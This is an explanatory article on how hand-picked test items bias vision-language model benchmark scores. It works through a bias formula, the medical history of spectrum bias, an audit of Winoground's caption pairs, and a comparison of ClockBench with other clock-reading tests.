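# Selection bias in hand-built benchmarks for vision-language models

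## What a benchmark score estimates, and how the choice of items shifts it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a chest X-ray and ask for a diagnosis. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report the percentage that a model gets right. Many of these benchmarks are small, and a few people chose or wrote all of the questions. If they included mostly rare and confusing cases, a model will look worse than it is in ordinary use, and if they included mostly textbook examples, it will look better. Selection bias is the gap between the expected score on the chosen questions and the score on the whole range of cases that the questions stand for.

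### Items, answer keys and baselines

An item is one test question with its image and its correct answer. *VHELM* (2024), a project by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, ran 22 vision-language models on 21 existing datasets. A model's score on each dataset is its average over pairs of prompts and reference answers. For multiple-choice questions, a program checks whether the model's answer matches the reference, so the average is the percentage correct, or accuracy. For some of the longer answers, a second model grades how close the response comes to the reference on a scale from 1 to 5. If the answer key, the set of answers counted as correct, has an error, a model that answers that item correctly loses the point. In a benchmark of fifty items, one such error lowers the model's score by two percentage points.

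A percentage score needs a comparison, usually a human baseline, which is the score of people who answer the same items. *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (Rädsch, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reports one for 37,171 questions about 1,704 images of animals, vehicles, kitchens and similar subjects. Up to six people answered each question, and the researchers stopped early once four agreed. People scored 93.7% overall, and the best of the 22 models compared, all from 2024, scored 72.4%. Another comparison is the image-free baseline, a model's score when it gets the questions without the images. If that score is high, the model can answer many of the items from their wording or from general knowledge.

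A hand-built benchmark is a test set whose builders chose or wrote each item, instead of drawing items at random from a defined source such as one hospital's scans for one year. Random sampling later does not undo the hand selection. *VHELM* draws at most 1,000 items at random from each of its datasets, so each subset is representative of its dataset. If the people who built a dataset favoured odd photographs, those photographs will be overrepresented in the subset too.

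### The target population

Most readers of a benchmark score want to know how the model would do on cases outside the benchmark. A hospital that reads that a model got 60% on a set of X-rays, for example, wants to know how it would do on the X-rays that the hospital's own patients will need next year. The benchmark score is an estimate of the model's score on the target population, which is the full range of cases, in their real proportions, that a claim is about. Because the target population depends on the claim, a benchmark has selection bias only with respect to a particular claim. The same fifty X-rays could be a reasonable sample of the cases that hospitals send to a specialist for a second opinion but a very poor sample of all the X-rays from an ordinary week.

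Practitioners often assume that public benchmarks are reliable proxies for their own use, according to *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for finding the items relevant to a given use in more than 20 benchmarks. This assumption depends on what testing specialists call content validity, the extent to which a benchmark's items adequately represent the entire domain of the capability in question.

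*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the news site Executive Gov summarizes it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for extra uncertainty, because another set of similar questions could have been easier or harder. However, a population of questions similar to the ones a benchmark's builders picked still reflects the builders' preferences, and it can differ a great deal from the cases that turn up in practice.

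### The bias formula

Suppose that the target population divides into several kinds of case, and write s for a kind. Let πₛ be the share of kind s in the target population, qₛ its share in the benchmark, and aₛ the model's accuracy on it. The shares together are the case mix. Accuracy in the target population is Σ πₛaₛ, an average in which each kind counts according to its real share. The expected benchmark score is Σ qₛaₛ. Subtracting the accuracy in the target population from the expected benchmark score gives the selection bias:

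bias = Σ (qₛ − πₛ) aₛ

For an example with two kinds of case, take the following figures.

| Kind of case | Share in practice | Share in the benchmark | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| Hard | 10% | 80% | 30% |

In practice the model is right in 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5% of cases. On the benchmark it is right in 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 30 = 43%. The bias is −45.5 points, even though every item is genuine and every answer in the key is correct.

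With only two kinds of case, the formula for the bias reduces to a product of two differences. The hard cases' share of the benchmark is 70 percentage points higher than their share of practice, and the model is 65 points less accurate on them than on routine cases, so the bias is 0.7 × −65 = −45.5 points. The bias is zero if either difference is zero, so even a benchmark with a very unrepresentative case mix gives the right score for a model that is equally accurate on both kinds of case. The bias shrinks as a model's accuracy on hard cases approaches its accuracy on routine ones.

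One benchmark can therefore have a different bias for each model, which can change their ranking. Another model that gets 90% of the routine cases and 45% of the hard ones would score 85.5% in practice, slightly worse than the model in the table, but it would score 54% on the benchmark and lead by 11 points. Results for real models vary. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark for predicting interactions between drugs and proteins, every model did worse on the negative examples that the eligibility rule had excluded, but the two trained models kept their order. It also reports that descendants of the Llama and Qwen model families were nearly tied on BBH and MuSR, two sets of questions for language models, but sorting the questions by two features produced gaps of six to eleven points, in either direction.

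A human baseline does not remove the problem either. If experts get 97% of the routine cases and 80% of the hard ones right, they lead the model in the table by 6.8 points in practice and by 40.4 points on the benchmark.

The formula assumes that the hard cases in the benchmark are about as hard as the hard cases in practice. But an author who picks one fracture out of a hundred may well pick the faintest. If the model's accuracy on the benchmark's cases of kind s is bₛ instead of aₛ, the bias gains a further term, Σ qₛ(bₛ − aₛ). Reweighting recomputes a score so that each kind of case counts in proportion to its share of the target population. This corrects the case mix but not the difference between bₛ and aₛ within each kind.

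*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a text-only test of knowledge about Taiwan, shows how a score shifts when only the mix of items changes. The full set has 255,854 items, too many to run on every model, so the researchers took at most 150 from each subject by a rule unrelated to whether any model answers them correctly. This gives small subjects far more weight than they have in the full set. A Qwen model that scored 82.19% on the full set would score 80.1% with the new weights, because it averaged 85.5% on subjects with at least 2,000 items and 77.4% on those with fewer than 500. The shift is only about two points because accuracy on large and small subjects differs by only about eight points. The researchers could calculate the shift because they had the full set to compare with, which people who build benchmarks by hand usually lack.

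### Why more items do not help

Selection bias is separate from sampling error, the chance variation that comes from using a limited number of items. For a score p on n independent items, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 43%, a benchmark of 50 items has an interval of about ±14 points, from 29% to 57%. With 5,000 items from the same mix, the interval narrows to about ±1.4 points, from 41.6% to 44.4%. The model's accuracy in practice, 88.5%, is far outside both intervals. The bias is still 45.5 points, because the bias formula does not include the number of items. The larger benchmark is worse in one respect, since its narrower interval gives readers more confidence in a wrong score.

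An experiment in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) had the same outcome with much milder selection. The data were people's satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 100, of AI responses. The researchers drew samples in which responses the participant had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as the others, then analysed each sample as if it were random. When the sample was 5% of the data, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion had a magnitude of only 0.029, and the resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online opt-in survey panel. As the samples grew, the bias stayed and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng called the Big Data Paradox in 2018. The researchers also note that nobody can check the selection, or a correction for it, from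 the collected labels alone, so finding this bias in a benchmark's scores takes outside information about the target population.

### How authors' preferences enter

A benchmark overstates difficulty when it makes a task look harder for the model than it is in the target population, so the score is too low (a negative bias in the formula). It understates difficulty when it makes the task look easier, so the score is too high. Authors can cause either one unintentionally, and several of their ordinary preferences shift the score in different directions.

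Benchmark authors take items from sources they know, whose contents someone else has already selected. A radiologist may start with one hospital's teaching collection, and a computer scientist with a photo dataset that colleagues already use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics, where benchmark authors reuse questions from AIME, an exam that candidates take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so benchmarks that reuse these questions understate the difficulty of the task, and a model's score on them does not predict how it handles larger numbers.

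Item writers also tend to prefer interesting cases, such as a rare tumour in an unusual place, to routine ones like a plain wrist fracture. Since rare cases are often hard, this preference probably tends to overstate difficulty. The exception would be a rare condition shown in so many textbooks that it may have appeared many times in a model's training data.

Requiring one unambiguous answer mostly has the opposite effect and raises scores. An item is useless for scoring if experts cannot agree on the answer, so authors leave out blurred photographs and scans that specialists read differently. Such cases are common in practice and are often the ones that models and people get wrong. To avoid ambiguity, Rädsch and colleagues set minimum thresholds for their program-generated questions. A question comparing the depth of two objects, for instance, required a substantial difference between them.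 They also prioritized images with many objects and object classes, which presumably made some questions harder. It is therefore difficult to say whether the two rules together raised or lowered the overall score.

Finally, authors know where models fail, and they have reason to prefer hard items because a benchmark that current models have nearly solved attracts little attention. Rädsch and colleagues say that, from the standpoint of resources, tasks should be hard for models and need little human annotation. The strongest form of this preference is filtering against models, which means keeping or revising items according to whether current models fail them. WorldBench's questions, for example, were revised until a leading model failed. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* treats it as a form of circular analysis to score models on items chosen using those same models' outputs.

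Authors who try to balance easy and hard items by eye rely on their sense of what is hard for people, which is a poor guide to what is hard for models. In Rädsch and colleagues' data, jigsaw puzzles were among the hardest tasks for models, while people had most trouble judging whether one object hid or touched another.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers met the same problem decades earlier in studies of diagnostic tests. These studies report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein gave two reasons why so many tests had seemed promising at first but later proved worthless. Researchers had sometimes failed to keep the reading of the test independent of the diagnosis. They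 had also studied too narrow a range, or spectrum, of patients with and without the disease, which can make a test look better than it is.

One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance that doctors measure in the blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that 35 of 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum had raised levels, while normal people had much lower ones. This suggested that CEA could be used for diagnosis or even screening. Later studies included patients with earlier cancers and patients with other bowel disorders that a doctor might confuse with cancer. Accuracy fell steeply, and doctors stopped using CEA for either purpose.

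Spectrum bias is selection bias that comes from evaluating a diagnostic test on unusually hard or unusually clear cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) point out in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that the 1978 paper did not use the term. They prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's performance really does vary from group to group. They explain that many diseases lie on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present and every test has some error, so misclassification is most likely for people near the cut-off. A comparison of very sick people with healthy ones includes few people near the cut-off.

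Usher-Smith and colleagues add a hypothetical example about a test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In a study of the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms of infection have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the clinic figures and a 50% chance by the population figures.

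In 1999 clinical epidemiologists measured the size of the effect across 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive test among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. Evaluations that compared a diseased group with a separate control group gave an odds ratio 3.0 times as high as evaluations in a clinical population, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 4.5. For example, raising a test's sensitivity from 72% to 85% and its specificity from 92% to 94% triples its odds ratio. A later analysis of 487 studies estimated the factor at 4.9 for severe cases against healthy controls, but this is weak evidence by itself because only five studies had that design and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The same analysis found a bias in the opposite direction when researchers selected patients because a doctor had referred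 them for the test. The odds ratio in those studies was about half as high, possibly because patients with obvious disease had skipped the test.

Excluding ambiguous cases also seems to matter. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) compares three studies of bedside ultrasound for clots in the deep veins. Two of them used convenience samples, with 146 patients in total, and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The third used a consecutive sample of 183 patients, taking every eligible case in the order it arrived. It required the examiner to call every scan positive or negative, even the unclear ones, and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Kohn and colleagues assume, but could not confirm, that the convenience samples had left out the unclear scans. If they are right, requiring every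 benchmark item to have one unambiguous answer would raise scores in the same way.

Kohn and colleagues also argue that a biased study can still be useful to a reader who knows the direction of the bias. If every flaw in a study would raise a test's measured accuracy, and that accuracy is still poor, then the test is poor. The familiar risk in diagnostic studies is that the cases are too clear-cut, which raises measured accuracy. People who build AI benchmarks often look for difficult cases, which can lower it, so the direction of the bias needs to be checked for each benchmark.

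### How benchmark authors usually choose items

The broadest evidence on current practice comes from Bean and colleagues, who narrowed 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. The selection criteria admitted benchmarks that use images as well as text, and 29 experts recorded how each benchmark was made. Of the benchmarks, 43.3% included new handcrafted items and 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and they sorted the benchmarks by how that sample was drawn. Many benchmarks combined sampling methods, so the categories overlap.

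| Sampling method | What the authors do | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Define the space of tasks and pick items within it strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Select from a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Take data that are readily accessible | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | Define the space of tasks and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

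The convenience row has two figures because the review is inconsistent. In their results, Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. In their recommendations, they give 27.0% as the total. By either figure, convenience sampling was more common than random sampling, the only one of these methods that by design keeps the benchmark authors' preferences out of the selection.

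These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the review excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. But only a very large error would change the overall pattern. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the models' results, and the standard methods address sampling error. For the benchmark in the example above, they would give the interval of ±14 points around 43% but would not reveal the 88.5%.

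## Winoground: four hundred hand-written caption pairs and what they tested

Winoground is a benchmark of 400 items that tests whether models understand word order. A small group of specialists wrote the captions and picked a photograph for each one. In 2022 the best models did little or no better on it than random guessing, which seemed to show that they hardly use word order. Later that year a second group of researchers checked each item and found that fewer than half test only word order.

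### The items

For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave four specialists in vision-and-language research and computational linguistics access to the Getty Images photo library and encouraged them to be as creative as possible. Each item they produced has two photographs and two captions that contain the same words, or at least the same word parts, in a different order. The writer had to prefer the intended pairings of photograph and caption to the swapped ones.

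In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The first matches a photograph of a bulb among plants, and the second matches one of plants inside a bulb. A model that uses only which words occur in a caption cannot distinguish the two. In earlier tests of this kind, the captions contained different words, so such a model could in principle succeed.

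### The three scores

Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested outputs a number for how well a caption fits an image. One was CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that converts the image and the caption into separate lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Each item has four possible pairings of caption and photograph, so a model outputs four numbers for it. The paper's three scores are calculated from these four numbers.

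| Score | What a model must do to get the item right | Chance | People | Best model tested | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | For each photograph, give the right caption the higher number | 25% | 89.5% | 38.0% | 30.75% |
| Image | For each caption, give the right photograph the higher number | 25% | 88.5% | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| Group | Do both | 16.7% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 8.0% |

Suppose a model scores the lightbulb item's correct pairings at 0.30 for the first photograph and caption and 0.27 for the second. It scores the first photograph with the second caption at 0.28, and the second photograph with the first caption at 0.26. Each photograph scores higher with the right caption (0.30 against 0.28, and 0.27 against 0.26), so the model passes the item on the text score. But the second caption scores higher with the wrong photograph (0.28) than with the right one (0.27), so the model fails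 the item on the image score and therefore on the group score.

A model that produced random numbers would get each comparison right half the time. The text score requires two separate comparisons to be correct, so chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the same holds for the image score. For the group score, both correct pairings must get higher numbers than both wrong ones. Four numbers form six possible pairs, each equally likely to be the two highest, and only one pair is right, so chance is 1/6.

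Scores below chance are to be expected from a model that barely registers word order, because it rates both captions almost equally for any one photograph. If it rates one photograph higher than the other, it picks that photograph for both captions and fails the item on the image score. Most of the models had a group score of 0% on items whose two photographs came from the same series. Thrush and colleagues took this to mean that the models always chose the same photograph, or the same caption, regardless of what they were matching it to.

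### What the 2022 scores seemed to show

Nine of the 19 model versions beat chance on the text score, but none beat chance on the other two scores. Thrush and colleagues concluded that models fall far short in compositional reasoning, the ability to work out what a caption describes from its words and their arrangement. They connected this with earlier work on text-only models, which could do well by knowing which words tend to occur together and so gave "the illusion of an understanding of word order".

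The human baseline came from crowd workers, who saw one photograph with one caption and answered whether they matched. At least ten people judged each pairing, and the share who answered yes became its score. This procedure probably underestimates human performance. For one item, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" both for a photograph of a child looking through the glass and for one of a child holding it at their side, and the tie counted as a failure. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would score substantially higher if they saw both photographs and both captions together.

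People and models also differed in which items were hard for them. People had a group score of 93.5% on captions with two main predicates, such as "left is blue and right is red", and 82.5% on captions with one. CLIP scored 1.9% on captions with two main predicates and 10.3% on those with one.

### The audit of the items

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, examined what each item requires besides an understanding of word order. They first skimmed the whole set. One of them then studied every item and took 29 pages of notes, which the group used to settle on six tags. The same person assigned the tags, the others checked them, and all of them discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

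| Tag | Items | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not compositional | 30 | The swapped words change meaning altogether, as in an idiom or a compound | "fishing for compliments" |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | A caption fits both photographs, or neither quite | The child with the magnifying glass illustrates the problem |
| Visually difficult | 38 | A detail that decides the answer is small, blurred or hidden | The colour of a person's eyes |
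| Unusual image | 56 | A photograph is unrealistic or very odd | |
| Unusual text | 50 | A caption is awkward, ungrammatical or hard to parse | "the water rests below the sail", for a boat |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The answer depends on common sense or outside knowledge | Reading the French words for hot and cold |
| No tag | 171 | A plain test of composition | |

The tags overlap: the 229 tagged items have 298 tags between them. The 171 untagged items are 43% of the benchmark.

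Most of the additional difficulty comes from the rule that both captions must use the same words, combined with the instruction to be creative. Few English sentences still make sense when their words change places. After finding a good first caption, a writer often has to accept a strained second one, like the caption about the boat. In other cases, the second caption describes something that rarely happens, and the only photographs of it are strange. Puns also satisfy the rule, and Thrush and colleagues include "it's a fire truck" with "it's a truck fire", and "presenting the watch" with "watching the present". But a fire truck and a truck fire are different things with different names, so a model can match the captions to the right images without working out how the words relate.

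The wordplay therefore raised some scores and lowered others. Diwan and colleagues found that CLIP had image and group scores of zero on the 38 visually difficult items. Models at that time took in images at low resolution, so the deciding detail may have been missing. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only on the non-compositional items, where the wordplay made the task easier. It also did better on the ambiguous items than on the benchmark as a whole, which one might not expect.

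However, removing the tagged items hardly changes the overall result. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a CLIP group score of 8.75% on all 400 items and 9.36% on the 171 plain ones. CLIP got 16 of the plain items right and 19 of the other 229 (8.3%). Its scores vary by about a point between runs. The largest version of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, goes from 13.25% to 15.20%, which is still below chance. With the plain items as the target population, the selection bias is only between −0.6 and −2 points. As the bias formula implies, it is small because these models were almost equally bad at both kinds of item.

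Two further experiments by Diwan and colleagues suggest that the failure was real but that word order only partly explained it. In the first, each model ranked all 800 photographs for every caption. A model that ignores word order can still rank the right photograph in the top two by putting both of the item's photographs there. CLIP ranked the right photograph in the top two for 54% of captions, and LXMERT, another model of the period, for 10%. So the models often failed to connect a caption with its photograph even when word order did not matter.

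In the second experiment, Diwan and colleagues added paraphrases of each caption, so that the two captions of an item no longer shared all their words. CLIP's group score rose from 9.5% to 9.75%. A simple classifier perfectly separated the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other in 81% of cases using LXMERT's internal representations of the text, and in 85% using those of a third model, UNITER. When the researchers assigned the paraphrases to two groups at random, the figures were 11% and 19%. Since these two models' text representations did distinguish the captions, the researchers conclude that the weak point was probably the connection between text and image. The evidence is weaker for CLIP, where the classifier succeeded in only 3.5% of cases, although a more flexible one beat chance by about ten points.

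### Benchmarks that a model can pass without the image

Other tests of composition had the opposite fault. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 composition tests, including Winoground. In most, a model sees one image and has to choose between its real caption and a wrong one. The real captions usually came from people, while the wrong ones came from a fixed rule or a language model. In the ARO benchmark, for example, the right caption "The boy is playing in the park" is paired with "The park is playing in the boy", which anyone can reject without seeing the picture.

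To measure how far this goes, Udandarao and colleagues gave the captions without the images to LLaMA 2, a language model. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities measures how likely it considers the whole caption:

L(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

The rule was to choose the caption with the higher L. Since each extra word lowers the sum, this rule favours short captions as well as plausible ones. A second version divides L by the caption's length, so the choice depends mainly on plausibility. The researchers also trained small captioning models and tested them without images, in some cases after further training on COCO, the photo collection from which many of these benchmarks take their captions.

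They published detailed results for three benchmarks, on all of which chance is 50%.

| Benchmark | CLIP, with the image | LLaMA 2, total likelihood | Best method without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCREPE | 72.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% |
| VALSE | 64.0% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| VL-Checklist | 71.6% | 71.1% | 79.2% |

Caption length has its clearest effect in the part of SugarCREPE where the wrong caption is longer because it has an added attribute. LLaMA 2 scored 93.6% there using total likelihood, but 51.6% after dividing by caption length. CLIP, which was given the image, scored 68.2%.

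These benchmarks understate the difficulty of composition, because a high score is possible without any compositional understanding. CLIP did not necessarily get its score this way. When the wrong caption in SugarCREPE names a different object, CLIP got 90.9% and the best method without the image got only 71.6%, so CLIP must have been using the picture. The evidence is also weaker for the rest of the 17 benchmarks. The researchers compared caption likelihoods on 12 benchmarks and found the largest gaps between right and wrong captions on six, including the three in the table.

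This shortcut does not work on Winoground. A method that never sees the photographs prefers the same caption for both, so it gets one wrong and its text score is zero on every item. Udandarao and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a model can both choose the right caption for each image and choose the right image for each caption, as Winoground's group score does. They also recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source and providing several of each per image.

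Finally, Udandarao and colleagues recommend against relying on one model to filter out the easy items. SugarCREPE used a grammar model and a common-sense model for this. Without images, the grammar model averages 52.7% on the finished benchmark, close to chance, but two closely related models average about 68% and a different language model 79.5%. The filter had removed only the cues that one model could detect. Udandarao and colleagues suggest choosing images and captions by hand instead, but Winoground acquired its idioms and odd photographs that way, so a hand-picked set also needs an audit.

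### Scores since 2022

Current models that produce text score far higher on Winoground than the models of 2022 did. Researchers usually score such a model by asking it whether the image shows the caption and taking the probability it assigns to "yes". With this method, *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) measured a group score of 69.75% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with a best earlier result of 58.75%. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open-weight models, and all of them beat chance, with group scores from 19.8% to 76.7%. The highest score came from Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model, so the strongest commercial models may well score higher. Some of the improvement could come from models having trained on the test items, which have been public since 2022.

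Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score underestimates models. They propose adding the numbers for the two correct pairings and counting the item as right if the sum exceeds that of the two wrong pairings. In the lightbulb example, 0.30 + 0.27 is more than 0.28 + 0.26, so the model would get the item right. GPT-4.1 gets 91.4% by this rule, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first result above human performance. The comparison is unfair because chance under the new rule is 50% instead of 16.7%, and the human figure of 85.5% comes from the stricter rule and from people who saw one pairing at a time. Even the older SigLIP, with a group score of 10.25%, gets 67% under the new rule. This suggests that SigLIP picks up some of the difference between the captions despite its low group score.

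The 2022 conclusion still holds for models like CLIP, which process image and text separately, but it no longer holds for models in general. *Long Story Short* (2025) reports a group score of about 10% for SigLIP. On *CompoSET* (2026), a newer benchmark whose examples differ by a single edit, CLIP models score below the 16.7% chance level on many of the tests.

The best open-weight model still scores 8.8 points below the human baseline, a gap of about 35 items. More items than that (46) are tagged as ambiguous, so the gap could come from the wording of the captions as easily as from weakness in composition. The tags also matter more for this model than they did for CLIP, which failed nearly every item. A model that gets three quarters of the items right could do much better on plain items than on tagged ones, and its overall score could then be well below its score on plain composition. Diwan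 and colleagues had asked later researchers to report results for each tag separately, which would show whether this is the case.

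## ClockBench: one person's clock faces against clocks in ordinary photographs

ClockBench tests whether models can tell the time from an analogue clock. Alek Safar built it in 2025 from clock faces of his own design. The best of the first 11 models tested read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, and people read 89.1%. Researchers in Edinburgh tested the same skill with 62 clocks in fairly plain styles, and a team in South Korea and Canada used thousands of photographs. Comparing the results could help show whether Safar's invented faces made models look worse at reading clocks than they are.

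### How Safar built and scored the set

Safar designed 36 faces and made five clocks with each, 180 in total, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The faces vary in their numerals (Roman or Arabic), orientation, hour markers and background colours, and some are mirrored. He made them from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training. Like the makers of some other benchmarks, he looked for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Nothing suggests that he filtered against models by throwing out clocks they read correctly, but this principle favours unusual faces over ordinary ones.

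There are four questions about each clock, 720 in all. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, the first asks whether the clock shows a valid time and, if so, what it is, including the seconds and date if the face shows them. The other three ask the model to add or subtract time, turn a hand by some angle, or convert the time to another time zone. The headline scores cover only the first question. Models that read a clock correctly almost always got its other three questions right, so they struggled with reading the dial rather than with the arithmetic.

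The margin for error depends on the clock. A clock with only an hour hand has a wider margin than one with three hands, because nobody can read it to the minute. Of the 180 clocks, 37 show an impossible time, and the right answer for those is that the clock is invalid.

The five people who provided the human baseline had a median error of three minutes, compared with an hour for the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weakest models had median errors of about three hours, which is what random guessing gives on a twelve-hour dial. For 61.7% of the clocks, no model could read the time.

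### Scores since the launch

The best score has risen about as fast as on many other benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 50.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High in March 2026 (50.1% in its chapter highlights). In *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, Illingworth (2026) found 36 models on the leaderboard in September 2026.

| Date | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
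| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Around the end of 2025 | Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The first row is not comparable with the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% at the launch but has 18.9% on the later leaderboard, probably because the later scores also give credit for recognizing impossible clocks. The launch scores that The Decoder reports all correspond to whole numbers of clocks out of 143, the number that show a possible time (13.3% is 19 of 143). The later scores fit whole numbers out of 180 (18.9% is 34 of 180).

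The difference matters because a program that answered "invalid" to everything would score zero by the first method and 20.6% by the second. The second score would have put it fourth on the leaderboard of twenty models from around the end of 2025, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 behaved a little like this program, calling 63.3% of the clocks invalid. Its launch score of 0.7% corresponds to one clock read correctly.

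The later scores therefore combine two skills, reading possible clocks and recognizing impossible ones. If the set still has 180 clocks, GPT-5.6 Sol Max got 120 right, which means it read between 58% and 84% of the possible clocks, depending on how many impossible ones it recognized. Even the lower figure is more than four times the best score at launch, so models have improved at reading clocks.

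The gaps between models are also very large, so a general statement about how well "models" read clocks won't be accurate for all of them. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena, a ranking of chatbots by human votes, but Stanford HAI lists it at 8.9% on ClockBench. On ClockBench's earlier leaderboard, the Instruct version of Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 14.4%. The impossible clocks can account for at most 20.6 points of that 25-point difference.

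### Two tests with other clocks

The low scores led to some broad claims. Stanford HAI wrote that AI models "still can't reliably tell time". The University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*, a press release about the Edinburgh test, says leading models can't reliably interpret the positions of clock hands. ClockBench directly supports only the narrower claim that the models of 2025 read Safar's clocks badly. The broader claims are about the clocks people encounter in everyday life.

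*Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) describes the Edinburgh test, ClockQA, as intentionally small. Its 62 clocks come in six styles: standard clocks, black dials, clocks without a second hand, Roman numerals, arrow-shaped hands, and "easy" clocks set exactly on the hour. Gemini 2.0 did best of the seven models, giving exactly the right time for 22.6% of the clocks. Three small open models had average errors of about three hours, no better than guessing.

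The easy clocks account for most of the correct answers. According to Saxena and colleagues' list of which models failed at each hour, the seven models made 23 correct readings of the twelve easy clocks. Their overall scores add up to 30 correct readings, so they made only 7 in 350 attempts at the other fifty clocks. Gemini 2.0 read nine of the twelve easy clocks correctly and only five of the other fifty. At a random moment, about one clock in sixty shows an exact hour, as the easy clocks do. Reweighting Gemini's results to that proportion lowers its score from 22.6% to about 11%, so in this respect the Edinburgh test understates the difficulty of reading clocks. Requiring an exact match has the opposite effect, since a person who is half a minute off has still told the time.

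The photographs come from TickTockVQA, a dataset of 12,483 images of analogue clocks introduced in *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the images from seven existing sources, including the photo collections COCO and Open Images and a set of film frames. At least two of them labelled each image with its hour and minute, and they settled disagreements by consensus. The 5,247 test images come from the same three sources as the tests in *It's About Time* (2021), which introduced a program built only for reading clocks. An answer counts as correct if it gives the right hour and is within two minutes of the labelled time.

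No model has a score on all three sets, but a few appear on two. A dash means that there is no score.

| | ClockBench | TickTockVQA | Edinburgh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of images | 36 invented faces | Photographs and film frames | Clock images in six styles |
| Size of test | 180 clocks | 5,247 images | 62 clocks |
| Tolerance | Varies with the clock | 2 minutes | None |
| People | 90.7% | – | – |
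| GPT-4o | 5% | – | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.1% (72B version) | 6.0% (7B version) | – |
| Best general model tested | 66.7% | 6.0% | 22.6% |

The figures in the bottom row are not comparable across columns. The 66.7% is from a leading model of 2026, while Choi and colleagues' zero-shot comparison (without extra training on clocks) covers open models with at most 12 billion parameters. They give examples of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro misreading photographs, but no scores for these models. The human figure they cite, above 90%, comes from another study, not from people reading these photographs.

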